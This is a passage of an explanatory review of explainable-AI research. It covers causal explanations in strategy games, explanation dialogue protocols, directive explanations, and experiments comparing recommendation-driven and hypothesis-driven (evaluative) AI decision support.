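Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, raised a different objection to action influence models. In many strategy games a player commands dozens of units at once, and each unit's type determines what it can do. An arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" is always present when units are destroying the base, so a spectator learns nothing from it. They therefore removed the actions from the arrows and looked for causal links among strategic quantities, such as the number of barracks on one side and of heavy soldiers on the other.

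Their program takes each pair of quantities and estimates how much a change in one would alter the other, given the values of the rest. It keeps an arrow only if almost all the estimates point in the same direction. In a simplified version of the game MicroRTS, with 14 quantities, this took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two standard discovery methods. The calculation assumes that the list of quantities, which experts chose, includes every one that matters. Neither this method nor that of Yu and colleagues needs a hand-drawn graph, but both need people to choose which quantities the graph includes.

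Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on eight experienced players of strategy games. With a causal graph of the current situation, the players got all eight predictions of what would happen next right. With feature-importance scores and the ability to look back at earlier moments in the game, they got four out of eight. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. One player at first thought two arrows contradicted each other because each showed one type of unit suppressing the other. The player needed help to see that the arrows represented a choice between producing one type and producing the other.

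Sonenberg has returned to the subject of causes with Howe and the Melbourne philosopher Sam Baron. Many XAI methods offer counterfactual explanations, which state how a decision would have changed if the inputs had been different. Baron's *Explainable AI and causal understanding* (2023) discusses the objection that it is unclear whether such explanations give people causal understanding, partly because researchers developed them separately from Pearl's account of causes. The project described in the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI* will try to base explanations on interventionism, a philosophical theory on which causes are, roughly, the things one could change to alter the outcome.

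Action influence models already use Pearl's framework, so the objection about separate development doesn't apply to them directly. But these models apply the framework to the game, while the new project is about the AI system's own decisions. The team plans to have people recruited online rate counterfactual and interventionist explanations for helpfulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and understandability. Ratings alone may miss the kind of understanding at issue. In Madumal's first study, the people who predicted the agent best did not rate their understanding significantly higher than the others did.

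### Rules for a conversation

People in the StarCraft II studies could choose a question from a menu and read the answer, but they couldn't dispute it. An earlier paper, *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), examines what people do when they can dispute an explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists had already proposed formal models of explanatory dialogue, but most were idealised and untested. The Melbourne researchers built their model from 398 explanation dialogues in journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots.

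They labelled each part of a dialogue by hand, for instance as a "why" question, an explanation, an acknowledgement or a counterargument, and looked for recurring sequences. In one sequence, the explainee challenged a claim, explainer and explainee argued about it, and the explanation resumed. This was common between humans, except in the Reddit sessions, but rare between humans and chatbots.

The resulting protocol treats a conversation as a game with permitted moves. After a question, the explainer may explain or ask for clarification. After an explanation, the explainee may accept it, ask a follow-up question or start an argument. Either party may then concede the point or counter it, and the conversation returns to the explanation. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

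An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton included a separate stage for checking whether the explainee had understood. The Melbourne protocol replaces this stage with the explainee's acknowledgement. This is closer to how people talk, since most kinds of dialogue in the data tended to end with an explanation rather than a check. But people often say they understand when they don't, so a system that follows the protocol could treat a polite acknowledgement as evidence that the explanation worked.

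The researchers tested the protocol with 14 players of Ticket to Ride, the railway game from the gaze experiments. An assistant used Singh's intention-recognition program to predict the opponent's plans and explained its predictions in a chat window. In one dialogue, the assistant said that the opponent was looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and would probably extend it to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, and the assistant described a likely path from there to Houston. The player disagreed and said the destination was El Paso. The assistant conceded and added that the opponent's gaze had now moved to El Paso. In the protocol's terms, the dialogue consists of an explanation, a follow-up question, a further explanation and a short argument that ends in agreement.

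Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players made moves in parallel, for example by asking a follow-up question and starting an argument before the assistant had answered. The researchers planned to extend the protocol to allow this.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assistant's side of every dialogue was bound to follow the protocol. The players believed they were chatting with a program, but the program only supplied predictions, and a person in another room put them into words according to the protocol. Only the players could break the rules. The result shows that people will mostly keep to the protocol over about 20 minutes of a game if their partner does. The researchers didn't compare it with another protocol, or test whether the conversations helped players understand the predictions or win.

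## Explanations that help people decide and act

People can understand why a system turned them down and still not know what to do about it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a $12,500 loan to Evan, who earns $30,000 a year. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that an income above $42,000 would have got him the loan, but not how to reach that income. A directive explanation would also include an action he could take, such as finding a second job.

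In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Singh, Dourish, Miller, Sonenberg and colleagues asked 54 people to act as loan officers and rank three explanations for each of 15 decisions. Explanations that suggested a specific action came first in 49% of the 810 rankings. Those that suggested only a general kind of action, such as reducing debt, came first in 26%, and plain counterfactuals in 25%. Evan's case was one of the exceptions, where many participants preferred the plain counterfactual because they found it condescending to tell someone to get a better job.

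Singh and colleagues later wrote a seven-question tool for rating how actionable an explanation is. The questions cover whether the information is socially appropriate, which addresses the complaint about condescension, whether it points to a feasible action, and whether the person can break that action into steps. In two studies with 165 people in all, one group picked the more actionable of two explanations and the other rated explanations with the tool. The first group preferred directive explanations to counterfactual ones. The second group's ratings of the two types differed significantly on only two of the seven questions for loans, and on one for predictions that an employee would resign. Directive explanations did better at giving explicit steps in both settings, but people could often work out a feasible action from a counterfactual by themselves.

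These participants were imagining themselves in the situation, so the tool measures how actionable an explanation seems. For *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Stiglic and colleagues (2023) asked 45 healthcare professionals and 51 patients with diabetes to compare explanations on a dashboard. They preferred charts that set a patient's measurements beside those of other patients. Neither team checked whether people acted on the advice or whether it worked.

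### The case against recommendations

People who make decisions with AI have to judge when to believe it. Over-reliance means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disagreeing with it when it is right. Explanations should help people tell whether the AI is right or wrong, but in experiments that Miller cites, they did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Many participants gave the explanations little attention.

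In his sole-authored paper *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the recommendations themselves are part of the problem. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and three chose Bluster. He calls Bluster's approach recommendation-driven and Prudence's hypothesis-driven, and he calls a system that works like Prudence evaluative AI.

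The show of hands is weak evidence. Miller cites experiments in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before they saw an AI's answer, for instance by having them decide first. This approach slightly reduced over-reliance on the AI, but participants liked it least.

His stronger argument is about how people reason. A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the system gave that answer. Most XAI methods help only with the second task. According to research, expert decision-makers use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence for and against each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

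A recommendation with its justification is little help with that, because it usually contains no evidence against the recommended option or for the alternatives. Miller makes the same criticism of contrastive explanations, which he had advocated in his survey. When a system explains why it chose A rather than B, it gives reasons for A. He would keep the contrast but let people compare any two options, whichever the system favours.

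His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and location on the back as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then look at another diagnosis before making the final decision.

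Miller intends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. He also raises the objection that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He replies that evaluative AI gives them more control and follows the way they already think. He doesn't expect it to reduce mental effort.

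### Weighing evidence for each option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system. Sonenberg and Singh were the other authors. To measure evidence, they used a quantity that the statistician I. J. Good had studied and that other researchers had recently brought into XAI. The weight of evidence that an observation x gives to a hypothesis h is:

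woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero does neither. By Bayes' rule, adding the weight to the logarithm of the old odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

Suppose a house's price must be low, medium or high, and all three are equally likely. The odds of "high" are then 1:2, or 0.5. One feature of the house is three times as probable if the price is high than if it is not, and another is half as probable. Their weights, using natural logarithms, are 1.10 and −0.69, which add up to 0.41. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The new odds are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.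 The evidence favours "high", but the price is still more likely to be low or medium. A chart of the weights shows how far the evidence moves a probability, so a reader also needs to know the starting probability.

The calculation works only if the two observations are independent, both among high-priced houses and among the rest. Le and colleagues used a model that assumes this independence, which is doubtful for houses. If older houses tend to have worse kitchens, for example, the model counts some evidence twice.

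The researchers also expected people to judge for themselves which features matter. Their formula lets a person set a multiplier on each weight to reflect the feature's importance. A doctor who saw that a skin-cancer model gave a lot of weight to thick hair in the image would set the multiplier for hair to zero.

### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and showed each of them 12 houses from Ames, Iowa. For every house, participants saw six features, such as its age and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

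The recommendation-driven group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. The hypothesis-driven group could look at the weights for all three price ranges but did not see the prediction. The explanation-only group saw the weights for the model's prediction but not which price range the model had predicted.

| | Recommendation-driven | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
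| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The hypothesis-driven group scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer. It disagreed with correct predictions somewhat more often than the recommendation-driven group, but agreed with wrong ones far less often.

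The explanation-only group didn't see the recommendation either and had the worst Brier score, so hiding the recommendation alone did not produce this result. In a second experiment, 95 other people wrote down the reasons for their answers. Those in the explanation-only group often ignored the weights and went by the features of the house, probably because it was hard to interpret evidence without knowing what it was evidence for. The hypothesis-driven group used the evidence more than the other two groups on 10 of the 12 questions.

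When the model was wrong, even the hypothesis-driven group chose its answer more than half the time. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Even without a recommendation, the model's mistakes remain in the evidence and can be just as persuasive there.

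Such mistakes would matter more in medicine. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a web application much like Miller's skin-lesion example. It finds visual features in an uploaded image and shows how much each one weighs as evidence for whichever of seven diagnoses the user selects. One version gives the features names such as "irregular streaks", while the other only numbers them, so users have to infer from example images what "Feature 3" is. On 140 test images, the evidence-based models classified lesions about as accurately as the ordinary neural networks they came from. The researchers had not yet tested the application with doctors.

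### When a recommendation would do better

The model in the house-price experiment was wrong half the time, which few people would accept in a real decision aid. The choice was reasonable for measuring over-reliance, but it favoured the hypothesis-driven group, whose advantage came from the cases where the model was wrong. A rough calculation from the published rates shows how much this matters. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and everyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction gets the right answer, then:

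share of right answers = *a* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − over-reliance)

| Model is right | Recommendation-driven | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 54% | 61% |
| 75% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| 90% of the time | 77% | 73% |

Compared with the other approach, recommendations make people 20.6 percentage points less likely to reject the model's answer when it is wrong and 6.6 points more likely to accept it when it is right. If everyone who rejects a wrong answer then picks the right one, the two approaches break even when the model is right 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6), or about 76%, of the time. Above that, recommendations would produce more right answers. But with three price ranges, people who reject a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. If only half of them picked the right range, the break-even point would fall to about 61%.

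This calculation is arithmetic, not an experimental result. It assumes that people would rely on a good model as much as on a bad one, and it treats all errors as equally serious. Still, it means that reducing over-reliance and improving decisions are separate aims. In the 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions. The language model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

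### Later tests

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement from evaluative AI. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the likelihood that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and whether the person smoked. One group had no AI help, and the other four groups each had a different kind. The evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for and another to see the evidence against.

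| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 |
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The evaluative AI group had the worst average, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the study doesn't show that the approach did harm. People in that group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those given only a recommendation. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group looked at evidence in every round.

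The experiments by Le and colleagues and by Kornowicz differed in several ways that could explain the results. Kornowicz's participants had more than three times as many features to consider and only four estimates to get used to the system. They also saw no evidence unless they asked for it, whereas Le's participants saw the evidence for a low price by default. Kornowicz thought this default could have anchored people's judgements. His task had only two possible answers, so participants didn't need to narrow down their options, which is one of the things Miller wanted evaluative AI to help with.

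The accuracy of the models may matter as much as any of these. Kornowicz drew each participant's four cases from a pool of 20 individuals, and his model was right about 15 of the 20. At 75% accuracy, the rates from the house-price experiment imply almost no difference between recommendations and evidence, so his result may conflict less with Le's than it appears to. His design was stronger in another respect, because it included people who worked without AI. Le and colleagues had no such group, so they showed that evidence was better than a recommendation from a poor model, but not that it was better than no help.

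Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI support for clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. In 12 simulated emergencies, 35 clinicians had to decide quickly whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When they had a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so the recommendation may not explain the improvement.

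The recommendations appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already chosen an answer, and often served as a check on it. Bluster, by contrast, speaks first. One emergency doctor found the recommendations useful even when wrong, because disagreement "forces me to stop and think". The summary organised the patient's information and marked abnormal vital signs, so it was a test of only part of Miller's proposal, in a setting where nobody has time to explore hypotheses.

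Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no gain in accuracy. They had 290 people solve word puzzles by judging whether 16 words contained a certain theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, one of which had no AI. The hypothesis-driven group took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

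Benk and Miller looked instead at how much evidence people wanted before they said yes. They measured this threshold with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false ones. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes zero. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say yes. For example, someone who accepted half of the real themes and 1% of the false ones would have a c of 1.16.

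The baseline in the experiment was also 1.16. Recommendations alone lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Hypothesis-driven support lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from having no AI. Benk and Miller call the effect of recommendations a "hidden bias" because people make different mistakes without making more of them. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were no less affected, though none of the participants were professionals making decisions in their own field.

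"Bias" may be too strong a word for this shift. A c of zero means no leaning either way, so the recommendations moved very reluctant people closer to neutral. Whether that is bad depends on which mistake is worse. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst, for whom a false match could mean accusing an innocent person. A doctor checking moles for melanoma might welcome the same shift, since missing a cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy.
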